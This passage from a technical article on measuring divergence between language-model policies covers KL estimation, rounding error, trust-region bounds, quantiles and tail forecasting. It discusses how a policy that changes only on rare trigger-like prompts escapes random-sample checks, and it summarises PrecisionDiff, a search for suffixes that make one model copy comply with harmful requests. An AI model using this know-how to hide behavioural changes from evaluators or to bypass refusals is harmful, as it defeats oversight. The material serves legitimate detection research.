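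With 1,000 reference responses to a prompt, the ceiling is 6.91 nats. Proving a KL of 5.91 nats on one of B's special prompts takes at least 369 reference responses to that prompt, and proving 20 nats takes at least 485 million. Simple methods come fairly close to the ceiling. For example, suppose the new policy always refuses a request, and none of 1,000 reference responses is a refusal. Then, with 95% confidence, the reference policy refuses at most 0.3% of the time. Sorting the responses into "refusal" and "other" gives a KL of at least 5.81 nats, again by the log-sum inequality. The developer must choose these categories before looking at the samples.

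The theorem limits how large a difference a developer can prove from samples, but detecting that a difference exists may still be easy. The limit doesn't apply when the reference's probabilities are available. McAllester and Stratos show that the error in estimating the average of a bounded log-probability shrinks as 1/√N, even if the average is large. Access to log-probabilities therefore matters most for very large divergences, which would take an impossible number of samples to measure from text alone.

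### Rounding error

Even a sum over the full vocabulary is subject to rounding error. If two distributions differ by a small relative amount d, their KL is roughly proportional to d², but the usual formula adds positive and negative terms of size d. These nearly cancel, and what remains may be mostly rounding error. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives as its simplest example two exponential distributions with rates of 1 and 1.0001. Their KL is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, but the PyTorch library returns exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

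Users of PyTorch have reported negative KL values since 2019, and the usual advice is to replace them with zero. That hides the negative errors and keeps the positive ones, so the corrected average tends to be too high. Yang and colleagues tested one-dimensional distributions and found that about 86% of 32-bit results were off by at least 1% when the true KL was near 10⁻⁷. At still smaller values, about 30% of results were negative. In the 16-bit format FP16, the same problems appear at around 10⁻³.

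These low thresholds matter because they apply to each token. Policy A's 0.0059 nats, spread over a 1,000-token response, average 0.0000059 nats per token, which is well below the threshold at which FP16 becomes unreliable but still above the 32-bit threshold.

Using more precision inside the KL function fixes only part of this, because the probabilities may already have lost accuracy when the program stored them. The 16-bit format bfloat16, for example, stores log-probabilities near −10 in steps of 0.0625. In tests that deliberately included many nearly identical distributions, this kind of input error changed the KL by at least 1% in 40% to 99% of batches, whatever the precision of the function. The remedy is to work from the logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. Yang and colleagues subtract the two models' logits first, which is accurate for nearby values, and then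 add up terms equivalent to

reference probability × (ρ ln ρ − ρ + 1)

None of these terms is negative, so they can't cancel each other, and they sum to the KL divergence because each set of probabilities sums to 1.

These errors can affect training. Yang and colleagues trained a student model that started as an exact copy of its teacher, with the KL between them as the only loss. The correct gradient was zero, so the student should not have changed. With PyTorch's standard loss, the student's top prediction ended up differing from the teacher's in up to 97% of cases.

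### The noise floor

Two programs can also give different probabilities for the same model. Developers often generate text with a fast inference engine and compute probabilities with separate training software. Qi and colleagues compared two such programs on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with identical weights. The ratio between the two programs' probabilities fluctuated strongly for low-probability tokens. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, was more stable. These fluctuations are a problem for tail measures, which depend heavily on large ratios, and they affect Rényi divergences even more than KL.

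The noise floor is the divergence measured when a policy is compared with itself. In a hypothetical example, if two engines running the same policy typically disagree by 2% on a token's probability, the KL between them is about 0.02²/2 = 0.0002 nats per token. Over 1,000 tokens this adds up to 0.2 nats, 34 times the KL of policy A.

The best way to lower the floor is to score both policies with the same engine, hardware, precision and batch size. The developer should then measure the remaining noise by comparing the reference with itself on the same prompts. This comparison has to include every difference in setup between the two real runs. If the new policy ran on a different machine from the reference, the two copies of the reference should also run on different machines. Two identical calls on one machine may return identical numbers, which could wrongly suggest a floor of zero.

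### Why noise affects the largest values most

Suppose every one of 1,000 prompts has a true KL of 0.1 nats, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.05. All summaries should equal 0.1, but the expected results are:

| Summary over 1,000 prompts | True value | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 99th percentile | 0.10 | 0.22 |
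| Average of the worst 1% | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Maximum | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Positive and negative errors cancel in the mean, leaving a standard error of only 0.0016. The maximum selects the prompt with the largest positive error, and the largest of 1,000 normal errors is expected to be about 3.24 standard errors above zero. Testing more prompts increases this inflation, and with 10,000 the expected maximum is 0.29. More prompts do reduce the separate error that comes from testing too few.

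The most direct remedy is to sample more responses per prompt. Sampling four times as many halves the standard error, which lowers the expected maximum to 0.18. This takes a lot of compute, most of which goes to prompts that will never be near the top.

Re-measuring only the top prompts takes less compute. The developer picks the 20 prompts with the highest estimates, discards those estimates, and samples new responses to each prompt. The old errors influenced the selection but don't affect the new estimates. Sampling ten times as many responses per prompt for these 20 adds 20% to the number of responses sampled in the first round. In the example, the highest new estimate is expected to be 0.13. To remove the remaining inflation, the developer can use the second round to pick one prompt and a third round to measure it. The third estimate is unbiased for that prompt, although another prompt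 may have a higher true KL.

A third option is to estimate how much of the spread is noise and subtract it. The variance of the estimates across prompts is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the noise, and the spread among responses to the same prompt gives the noise part. Each estimate then moves toward the overall mean:

adjusted KL = mean + (true variance / total variance) × (estimate − mean)

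In the example, the estimates vary no more than noise alone would explain, so the true variance is about zero and all of them move to 0.1. If the standard deviation of the estimates were 0.1 instead of 0.05, the factor would be 0.75, and an estimate of 0.5 would become 0.4.

This works well when the true values are roughly normally distributed, but B's are zero on 99.9% of prompts and 5.91 on the rest, so their variance is only 0.035. If every estimate had a standard error of 1 nat, the factor would be 0.034, and a correct estimate of 5.91 on a special prompt would shrink to about 0.2. Re-measuring that prompt would confirm that its KL is near 5.91, so a developer looking for rare changes should re-measure the top prompts before adjusting any estimates.

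## The largest divergence over contexts

The maximum per-context KL is the largest KL over all contexts in a stated set. A limit of 0.01 nats on this maximum accepts A and rejects B, while the same limit on mean KL accepts both. Reinforcement learning researchers use the maximum to prove that a training step improves a policy, although the algorithms they run usually limit the average.

### A proof about the maximum, an algorithm with the average

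Suppose a developer has data from an old policy and wants to know whether a new one would earn more reward. A common estimate, the surrogate objective, looks only at the states (the situations in which a policy acts) that the old policy visited, and compares the two policies' actions there. It ignores the fact that different actions lead to different states. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, bounded the resulting error:

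reward of new policy ≥ surrogate − C × maximum KL(old ‖ new), with C = 4Aγ/(1 − γ)²

The KL divergence compares the two policies' action probabilities in a single state, and the maximum is taken over all states. The discount factor γ sets how much less a reward counts with each step of delay. A is the largest advantage, the most that any action's expected reward differs from the old policy's average in the same state.

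The proof runs the two policies side by side. Let α be the largest total variation distance between them in any state. They can then be made to choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α at each step. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first disagreement, so the error comes only from cases with two or more, and is proportional to α². Since α² is at most the maximum KL, the bound follows. The distance has to be limited in every state because the new policy may often visit states that the old one rarely reached.

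An algorithm that maximizes the right-hand side at each step can never lower the reward. But with γ = 0.99 and A = 1, C is 39,600. Such a large penalty allows only tiny steps, so Schulman and colleagues replaced it with a fixed limit on the KL. Limiting the maximum KL would require a separate constraint for every state, which is too many to optimize or estimate, so they limited the average KL over the states that the old policy visited.

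Schulman and colleagues could test the maximum version only on cart-pole, a simple problem in which a policy with six parameters balances a pole on a moving cart. The maximum version learned somewhat more slowly than the average version, and they concluded that the two limits have a similar effect. This is weak evidence that the same holds for language models, because a linear policy with six parameters can hardly change its behaviour in one state without changing it in many others, whereas a language model can learn to respond differently to a single trigger.

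Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, later proved a guarantee for the average version. If the average KL is at most k, one training step can lower the reward by at most

√(2k) × γA′/(1 − γ)²

A′ is the largest expected advantage of the new policy's actions in any state, so the guarantee still depends on a worst case. With k = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and A = 1, limiting only the average KL allows A′ to reach 1, which gives a bound of 1,400. If the maximum KL is also at most 0.01, A′ can't exceed 0.141, and the bound falls to 198. When each reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted total is at most 100, so both bounds are too large to be useful.

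Language model training still replaces the maximum with an average. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) states the bound with a maximum over prompts, then limits the average over a batch "for tractability". A batch of 32 prompts has a 97% chance of containing none of policy B's special prompts, in which case the batch average is exactly zero.

### Why no average can bound the maximum

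No function of mean KL can bound the largest per-prompt KL. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove the same for single tokens in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They measure KL(reference ‖ new) for the next token, where the reference is the policy that generated the training responses. The maximum token KL is the largest of these values over all contexts, and the sequence KL is their expected sum along a response sampled from the reference.

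Their Proposition 3.10 states that no function f satisfies

maximum token KL ≤ f(sequence KL)

for all pairs of policies. To prove it, take two policies that agree in every context except one. Let that context be the beginning of a response that the reference writes with probability p, and let the token KL there be K. The maximum token KL is then K, and by the chain rule the sequence KL is pK. Now fix the sequence KL at some value s by setting p = s/K. Since K can be as large as we like, f(s) would have to be larger than every number, which is impossible.

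Li and colleagues keep K at 1 and let p shrink to zero, which shows that a small sequence KL doesn't imply a small maximum. This example doesn't rule out a constant f, so proving the full proposition also requires K to grow. K has no upper limit because the new policy can give almost no probability to a token that the reference uses half the time.

As with Markov's inequality for prompts, the sequence KL limits the token KL in common contexts. If the sequence KL is s, a context that the reference reaches with probability p has a token KL of at most s/p.

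### What the guarantee is worth at 4,096 tokens

Even a known maximum gives a weak guarantee for long responses. Li and colleagues consider rewards between 0 and 1 and bound the gap between the surrogate and the true change in average reward. Let T be the number of tokens, k the maximum token KL, and v the maximum total variation distance for one token. At position t, the error is at most twice the product of two factors:

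- the effect of the changed next-token choice on the expected reward, which is at most 2v
- the shift in the distribution of contexts by that point, which is at most (t − 1)v, because each earlier token can add up to v

Summing over all positions gives the classical bound:

error ≤ 2T(T − 1)v² ≤ T(T − 1)k

The last step uses Pinsker's inequality. Doubling the response length roughly quadruples the bound, because there are twice as many positions and the distribution of contexts can shift twice as much.

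The new bounds limit the drift more tightly. By the chain rule, the KL between the two distributions of contexts is at most (t − 1)k, so Pinsker's inequality limits the shift to √((t − 1)k/2), which grows more slowly than (t − 1)v. Another option is to use one limit for all positions, the total variation distance V between whole responses, which gives an error of at most 4TvV. For 4,096 tokens, a maximum token KL of 0.0001 and a sequence KL of 0.01, the results are:

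| Limit on the drift | Growth with length | Bound from KL values alone | Bound if also v = 0.005 and V = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | T² | 1,677 | 839 |
| Square root | T^1.5 | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Whole response | T | 8.2 | 4.1 |

The improvement is about 205-fold when the inputs are the same. Li and colleagues report a 409-fold improvement, from 1,677 to 4.1, but those two numbers come from different columns.

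They also call the new guarantee non-vacuous, which is hard to accept for a bound of 4.1. When all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward can't change by more than 1, and here it can't change by more than V, which is 0.05. To prove an improvement, the surrogate would have to exceed 4.1 and so overstate the true gain at least 80-fold. The bound therefore gives a developer no usable information beyond V.

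The adaptive bound is more promising. It multiplies the average total variation distance at each position by a factor of at most 4√(Tk/2), where T is the length in tokens and k is the maximum token KL. The surrogate gain can't exceed the sum of those distances, so a proof of improvement is possible when the factor is below 1. At 4,096 tokens, the factor can reach 1.81 with k = 0.0001 but stays below 0.58 with k = 0.00001. The theory would therefore be informative if someone could establish that the maximum token KL is below about 0.00003 nats.

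### Trust Region Masking

Li and colleagues propose a training method that compares the two policies at every token of each stored response. If the KL exceeds a threshold at any token, the method excludes the whole response from the update. Removing only that token would leave the policies just as far apart in that context.

Routing can cause such outliers in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model uses. In Li and colleagues' example, this changes a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001, which implies a KL of at least 5.89 nats. If the other 4,095 tokens match perfectly, the average over the response is 0.0014 nats, which is within a limit of 0.002 on the average, but the outlier exceeds a limit of 0.1 on the maximum. A response of the same length with 0.05 nats at every token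 would stay within the limit on the maximum, even though its total is 205 nats and its average is 25 times the limit on the average.

The experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, fits this explanation. Li and colleagues trained it on mathematics problems, using one program to generate responses and another to compute updates, and tested it on AIME 2025. Training was stable with either a limit of 0.05 on the maximum or a limit of 0.001 on the average. Looser limits of 0.1 on the maximum and 0.002 on the average each failed alone but worked together. The experiment covers only one model and one benchmark. Even the strictest limit on the maximum is 500 times the value of k in the table, so the proofs don't explain why training was stable. A more likely explanation is that discarding responses with extreme density ratios makes the updates less noisy.

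Li and colleagues also say that accepting responses doesn't prove the condition behind their bound, because the condition covers every context that the reference can reach, while the method checks only contexts in sampled responses. Masking removes responses only if the condition fails, and then the bound doesn't apply, even to an update made from accepted responses. They recommend keeping the acceptance rate above 70% as a diagnostic, but a single rejection disproves the condition unless measurement error caused it. A high acceptance rate doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate either, because the few rejected responses can have very large density ratios and contribute much of the surrogate's value.

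An appendix gives a guarantee that doesn't need the condition. It subtracts the share of rejected responses from the guaranteed improvement, so an acceptance rate of 70% lowers it by 0.3 when rewards range from 0 to 1. It also needs a separate error bound for the accepted responses. The version of this bound based on sampled tokens grows exponentially with response length. Even if no token's log density ratio exceeds 0.001 in absolute value, the factor for the first of 4,096 tokens is about 59.

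### Small differences that add up

*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues against using the same limit for every token. Among the methods it criticizes is that of Qi and colleagues, which blocks updates that would push a token further from the reference once its total variation distance exceeds a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, the new policy can differ from the reference by 0.15 at every token of a 1,000-token response. By the end, it may be continuing a text that it would almost never have written. A change to one token also affects all the tokens after it, so earlier changes affect more of the response.

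Mao and colleagues set stricter limits on early tokens and add a budget for the weighted average distance over the response so far. If the average exceeds the budget, the limit on the next token tightens. For one model they combined a per-token limit of 0.15 with a budget of 0.015. In their theorem, this lowers the error bound to about an eighth of its value under a uniform limit, but at 8,000 tokens the bound is still in the hundreds of thousands.

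The evidence for the method comes from training runs. The table shows the average percentage of AIME problems solved over three years of the competition:

| Training method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| Masking by maximum | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| Masking by average | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
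| Uniform per-token limit | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| Budget for each beginning | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

Masking by the maximum did worse than masking by the average on all four models, and worse than ordinary GRPO on two. In a separate test on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, masking by both matched the uniform limit but scored below the budget method. Randomly reassigning the position-dependent limits to other tokens lowered the score, which supports the claim that early tokens matter more. Mao and colleagues were testing their own method, and they selected each run's best checkpoint on the same problems they used to report its score, so the exact margins deserve some caution.

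These results are about controlling training, and a measure that works poorly as a training rule can still be good at detecting rare behaviour. But the objection that token divergences add up over a response applies to measurement too. A maximum token KL of 0.01 nats allows a per-prompt KL of up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, which is more than policy B reaches on its special prompts. A developer who cares about whole responses should therefore use the maximum per-prompt KL. The token maximum is more useful for finding where a response changes.

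### The maximum in the sample and the true maximum

The sample maximum, the largest KL among the tested contexts, is a lower bound on the true maximum over a larger set. Adding contexts can raise it but never lower it. Ignoring measurement error, the sample maximum for policy B is zero until the sample includes a special prompt. It takes about 3,000 random prompts to have a 95% chance of including one.

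How quickly the sample maximum grows depends on the tail of the distribution. If per-prompt KL follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 nats, the expected sample maximum is 0.52 with 100 prompts and 0.98 with 10,000. If the share of prompts with a KL above t instead falls in proportion to 1/t², the same increase in prompts multiplies the typical maximum by ten. Sample maxima are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of contexts of the same kind. Noise in the KL estimates raises the sample maximum further.

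For token contexts, response length matters too, as Li and colleagues point out for their masking rule. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, independently of the others, then 90% of 1,000-token responses contain no such token, compared with 20% of 16,000-token responses. A model that writes longer answers will therefore tend to have a higher sample maximum, even if it differs from its reference no more per token.

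The true maximum is easy to obtain for a small, fixed set of contexts. If a developer measures the KL on each of 20,000 logged prompts, the largest value is the maximum for that set, apart from estimation error. Finding the maximum over every context the model can reach is practically impossible. A language model normally gives every token a positive probability, so unless the sampling method excludes unlikely tokens, the model can reach every possible string up to the length limit. The largest KL may well occur after gibberish that no user will ever see. The maximum over a sample is not an upper bound on the KL over such a set, but it does give a confidence bound on a high quantile.

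### Searching for the worst prompts

A directed search can raise the lower bound much faster than random sampling. It uses results from earlier prompts, or information from inside the models, to choose which prompt to try next. Any prompt it finds, even an unusual one, is valid evidence about the maximum as long as the developer remeasures the KL on that prompt with fresh samples.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, show how large the difference can be. Their tool, PrecisionDiff, compares two copies of a model that have the same weights but run in different number formats. For each of 50 harmful requests, it searches for added text that makes one copy refuse and the other comply. The table gives the share of requests for which each method succeeded within 200 steps, using two 16-bit formats:

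| Search method | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 2% | 0% |
| Fuzzing (random changes to inputs) | 8% | 0% |
| Genetic algorithm | 8% | 0% |
| Attack aimed at one copy only | 50% | 8% |
| PrecisionDiff | 72% | 68% |

On Llama-2-7B, the first three methods found no such inputs, although at least 34 of the 50 requests had one. A developer who used only those methods might have concluded that the two copies behave identically. PrecisionDiff takes about 1.9 times as long per step as the attack on one copy because it runs both, but its successful searches took fewer steps on average. As a control, Wang and colleagues loaded both copies in the same format and got identical outputs, so the disagreements come from the number formats.

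These success rates come from difficult prompts, so they aren't rates in ordinary use. Two copies can also disagree when the KL is small, because the models in the main tests always chose the most likely token. If one copy gives "Sure" a probability of 50.1% and "Sorry" 49.9%, and the other reverses these, they will begin with different words even though the KL for that token is only 0.000008 nats. With random sampling, both copies would choose each word about half the time. A developer who wants the maximum KL should therefore search for high KL directly, and use disagreements in the text to find behaviour worth investigating.

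A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than one that succeeds, since the search method may have been too weak. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some pairs of models differ on some inputs, but no efficient procedure can find any of these inputs by querying the models.

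## Quantiles and tail averages of the per-prompt divergence

A single prompt can determine the maximum divergence, and a random sample may well miss that prompt. Quantiles and tail means also describe the high end of the distribution, but a random sample can estimate them because they depend on shares of prompts.

The divergence quantile at level β, such as 99%, is the lowest value that per-prompt KL stays at or below on at least a share β of prompts. The tail mean at the same level is the average per-prompt KL over the worst 1 − β of prompts. If Q(p) is the quantile at level p, then

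tail mean = 1/(1 − β) × ∫ Q(p) dp, with p running from β to 1

In finance, where investors use both measures to describe possible losses, their names are value at risk and conditional value at risk. For the two example policies they give, in nats:

| Summary of per-prompt KL | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0059 | 0.0059 |
| 99% quantile | 0.0059 | 0 |
| 99.9% quantile | 0.0059 | 0 |
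| 99.95% quantile | 0.0059 | 5.91 |
| Tail mean, worst 1% | 0.0059 | 0.59 |
| Tail mean, worst 0.1% | 0.0059 | 5.91 |

Special prompts make up a tenth of B's worst 1%, so the tail mean there is 0.1 × 5.91 = 0.59. A changed more than B when measured by the 99% and 99.9% quantiles, but far less when measured by either tail mean.

A tail mean is at least as large as the quantile at the same level β. It is at most the mean KL divided by 1 − β, because the worst prompts can't contribute more than the whole mean. B's worst-1% tail mean equals this upper limit.

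The tail mean also equals the highest mean KL that could result from a change in how often people send each prompt, provided no prompt becomes more than 1/(1 − β) times as common. With β at 99%, B's special prompts could become 100 times as common, which would make them 10% of all prompts and raise the mean to 0.59 nats.

### What each summary misses

A quantile doesn't depend on how large the values above it are. If B answered its special prompts with the improbable string from the reward-model search, at 1,340 nats each, B's 99.9% quantile would still be 0, but its worst-1% tail mean would rise from 0.59 to 134 nats.

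Quantiles can also jump when usage changes slightly. If B's special prompts made up 0.11% of use instead of 0.1%, its 99.9% quantile would rise from 0 to 5.91. In a random sample of 20,000 prompts, the measured 99.9% quantile has a 44% chance of being 5.91 and is otherwise 0. The measured worst-1% tail mean is much more stable, at about 0.59, give or take 0.13.

The tail mean can also dilute a large shift on a few prompts by averaging it with smaller ones. A policy with a KL of 0.59 nats on 1% of prompts has the same worst-1% tail mean as B, although its largest shift is a tenth the size of B's. Their worst-0.1% tail means differ, at 0.59 nats for this policy and 5.91 for B, so it helps to report more than one level.

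### How many prompts a quantile takes

A developer can put an upper confidence bound on a quantile without knowing anything about the shape of the distribution. Let q be the true quantile at level β, and suppose the developer measures KL on n independent random prompts. The sample maximum is below q only if all n values are below q. By the definition of q, each value has a probability of at most β of being below it, so

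P(sample maximum < q) ≤ βⁿ

To be 95% confident that the sample maximum is at or above the quantile, the developer needs βⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln β:

| Quantile | Independent prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

As a rule of thumb, this is three divided by the share of prompts above the quantile.

With more prompts, a value below the maximum can serve as the upper bound. The k-th largest value is below the true quantile q only if fewer than k prompts have a KL of q or more, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that. With 1,000 prompts, the fifth-largest value is a 95% upper bound on the 99% quantile. Suppose per-prompt KL follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 nats, so the true 99% quantile is 0.46 nats. The bound then averages 0.63 nats using the largest of 299 values and 0.54 nats using the fifth-largest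 of 1,000.

The developer has to choose the level and k before looking at the results, and the prompts have to be a random sample from the population the claim is about. The bound applies to the measured values, including any noise in them.

For policy B, the bound can be correct even when the sample misses the special prompts. A sample of 299 prompts has a 74% chance of containing none of them. The sample maximum is then 0, which equals B's 99% quantile.

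### Five hundred prompts from policy B

The chance that 500 random prompts include none of B's special ones is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, the 61% given earlier. When that happens, every summary of the sample is zero, including the mean and its usual standard error, so the data show no sign of a problem.

The estimated mean is wrong in the other samples too. About 30% of samples contain exactly one special prompt, which gives an estimate of 5.91/500 = 0.0118 nats, twice the true value of 0.0059. In the remaining 9% of samples, the estimate is at least four times the true value.

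A mean usually takes fewer prompts to estimate than a high quantile, but for B it takes more. Estimating B's mean with a 10% standard error takes about 100 special prompts, or about 100,000 prompts in total. If 500 sampled prompts all have a KL of zero, we can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.6% of prompts have a KL above zero. That bound is true of B, though the sample can't establish a much tighter one.

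### Why the tail mean needs a cap

The quantile bound holds however high the KL is on the most extreme prompts, but bounding the tail mean requires a limit on their KL because the mean includes them.

Suppose a developer tests 2,995 randomly sampled prompts and measures a KL of zero on each. With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of all prompts have a higher KL. If 0.1% do, they make up a tenth of the worst 1%, and if each has a KL of K nats, the mean over that 1% is 0.1 × K nats. Unless K has a known upper limit, the developer can't use these measurements to put an upper bound on the tail mean or the overall mean.

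The per-prompt KL between language models has an upper limit, but it's too high to be useful. If the reference never gives a token a probability below one in a billion, the KL is at most 20.7 nats for one token and 20,700 nats for a response of 1,000 tokens. The bound on the tail mean would then be 2,070 nats.

One solution is to clip the values, for example by counting any per-prompt KL above 10 nats as 10. The same 2,995 prompts then give a bound of 1 nat on the worst-1% tail mean, and 29,956 prompts give a bound of 0.1. Another is to use a divergence with a built-in maximum, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which never exceeds ln 2. *Sparse but Critical* uses it partly because a few extreme values can't dominate its averages. Both solutions make large shifts harder to tell apart. On B's special prompts, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between whole responses is about 0.68 nats, and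 for the 1,340-nat string it would be 0.69.

### Bounds on all quantiles at once

A developer may want to choose the summary after seeing the data, which the simple quantile bound doesn't allow. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) gives a method that allows this for the losses of any prediction system, and it applies equally to per-prompt KL.

The method sorts the n measured losses from lowest to highest and computes a share bᵢ for each position i. With 95% confidence, simultaneously for all positions, at least a share bᵢ of all cases have a loss no higher than the i-th value. The method assigns the share remaining above the highest measured loss to the cap, which is the largest possible loss. This gives a pessimistic version of the whole distribution, and any of its quantiles or tail means is a valid upper bound on the true one.

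This flexibility loosens the bound on a single quantile only slightly. In a test on labelling objects in images, with losses between 0 and 1, the simple order-statistic method gave an upper bound of 0.166 on the quantile, and Berk–Jones, a simultaneous method, gave 0.179. The actual value was about 0.13. The tail mean was harder to bound. The best upper bound, from a version of Berk–Jones adapted to the tail, was 0.419, about twice the actual value of 0.207.

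Some standard methods give no useful bounds far into the tail. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality allows the same error at every level of the distribution. With 2,995 prompts that error is 2.2 percentage points, so it can't bound any quantile above 97.8%, whereas the sample maximum alone bounds the 99.9% quantile. In the image test, the inequality gave a tail-mean guarantee of 1.0, the largest loss possible. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) criticizes the approach of Snell and colleagues for often overestimating the risk, and notes that later methods give tighter bounds.

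### Extrapolating beyond the tested prompts

Bounding the 99.999% quantile from order statistics takes about 300,000 prompts. Extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample, can estimate higher quantiles from fewer prompts by assuming a shape for the tail.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use it to predict how a model will behave on far more queries than a developer can test. Instead of KL, they measure each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's response shows a specified behaviour. They convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that for high scores

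ln(share of queries with a higher score) = a × score + b

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. On this line, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the 99% quantile of p is 0.0045%, where −ln p is 10, and the 99.9% quantile is 0.67%, where it is 5. The forecast then halves −ln p at each further step, which gives 8% for the 99.99% quantile and 29% for the 99.999% quantile.

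The justification is a theorem that, for many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three forms. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that falls exponentially, which makes the line straight. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel form by analogy with the scaling laws of language model training, so the main evidence for it is how well the forecasts work.

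They tested it on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. The forecasts used between 100 and 1,000 of them to predict results for up to 90,000 others, or 500,000 with resampling. The comparison method fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in factors of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was off tenfold:

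| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the new queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a given probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 means the estimate was off by a factor of about 50, although many of these probabilities were tiny. The average error for the highest probability fell from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The error for the highest probability was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for reporting the highest value in the test set.

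Forecasts of the highest probability were too low 34% of the time, against 72% for the comparison method. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest value among n queries as the quantile at level 1 − 1/n. The actual maximum exceeds the true quantile with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, so a perfect quantile forecast would be too low about 63% of the time, rather than the 50% they treat as ideal. At 34%, the forecasts seem to be too high on the whole, which is the safer error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

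*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme value theory to forecast the chance that the worst of n queries exceeds a threshold. If a share F of queries stays at or below the threshold, that chance is 1 − Fⁿ. The 7,725 test queries are 25 paraphrases each of 309 originals, so they probably contain less information about rare queries than 7,725 independent ones would.

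### When the fit fails

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that the forecasts of Jones and colleagues assume that the line stays nearly straight out to the predicted level and that the test set includes the kinds of tasks that will score highest in deployment.

For many common distributions, quantiles don't lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the tail probability. For normally distributed scores, a line through the 99% and 99.9% quantiles puts the 99.999% quantile at 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, but the true value is 4.3. The error is larger with heavy tails. If the share of scores above t is 1/t², the same method predicts 75, but the true value is 316.

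Policy B violates the assumption about the test set. Suppose the KL values on its ordinary prompts were exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.01 nats. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no special prompt. A line fitted to a sample without special prompts would fit well and give an estimate of about 0.12 nats for the 99.999% quantile, but the true value is at least 5.91 nats. A better curve wouldn't help, because the ordinary prompts contain no information about the special ones.

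Applying the method to per-prompt KL also requires choosing whether to extrapolate KL or its logarithm. Suppose the 99% quantile is 0.5 nats and the 99.9% quantile is 1 nat. A straight line in KL adds 0.5 nats each time the tail probability falls tenfold, which gives 2 nats at 99.999%. A straight line in the logarithm of KL doubles the value each time, which gives 4 nats. Ten data points are rarely enough to tell which line is right, and the accuracy that Jones and colleagues report for elicitation probabilities isn't enough either. The forecast is useful for deciding how many more prompts to test, but it isn't a confidence bound.

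### Token quantiles of compressed models

Most published divergence quantiles are for single tokens, and many come from llama.cpp, the program behind the WikiText-2 measurements described earlier. *Perplexity*, the documentation of its measurement tool, compares two 16-bit versions of Llama 3 8B in one example. The median KL was 0.000013 nats, the mean 0.000025, the 99% quantile 0.00022, the 99.9% quantile 0.0008 and the maximum 0.0122. The maximum was almost 500 times the mean even though the two versions were nearly identical. More than a tenth of the values were slightly negative because of numerical error.

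More heavily compressed models show how much the choice of summary matters. Bartowski, who publishes compressed models on Hugging Face, compared eleven versions of Meta's Llama 4 Scout in *Comparing sub 50GB Llama 4 Scout quants (KLD/Top P)*. Five are shown here, with token KL in nats. "Modified" versions include Bartowski's changes to the compression method.

| Version | Size (GB) | Mean | 99% quantile | 99.9% quantile | Maximum |
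|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ3_XXS, modified | 45.0 | 0.164 | 1.60 | 4.23 | 28.2 |
| UD-Q2_K_XL, by Unsloth | 42.6 | 0.185 | 1.84 | 4.21 | 23.3 |
| Q2_K_L, modified | 44.0 | 0.217 | 2.11 | 11.73 | 24.2 |
| Q2_K_L, standard | 40.6 | 0.332 | 2.97 | 12.77 | 17.6 |
| IQ2_S, modified | 34.3 | 0.361 | 3.24 | 6.69 | 17.6 |

IQ3_XXS has the lowest mean of all eleven versions but the highest maximum. Bartowski wasn't very concerned about the maximum because the 99.9% quantile is reasonable. A maximum comes from one token, so it is a poor basis for ranking these models. The standard Q2_K_L, for example, has the lowest maximum of the eleven (17.56) but the highest 99.9% quantile.

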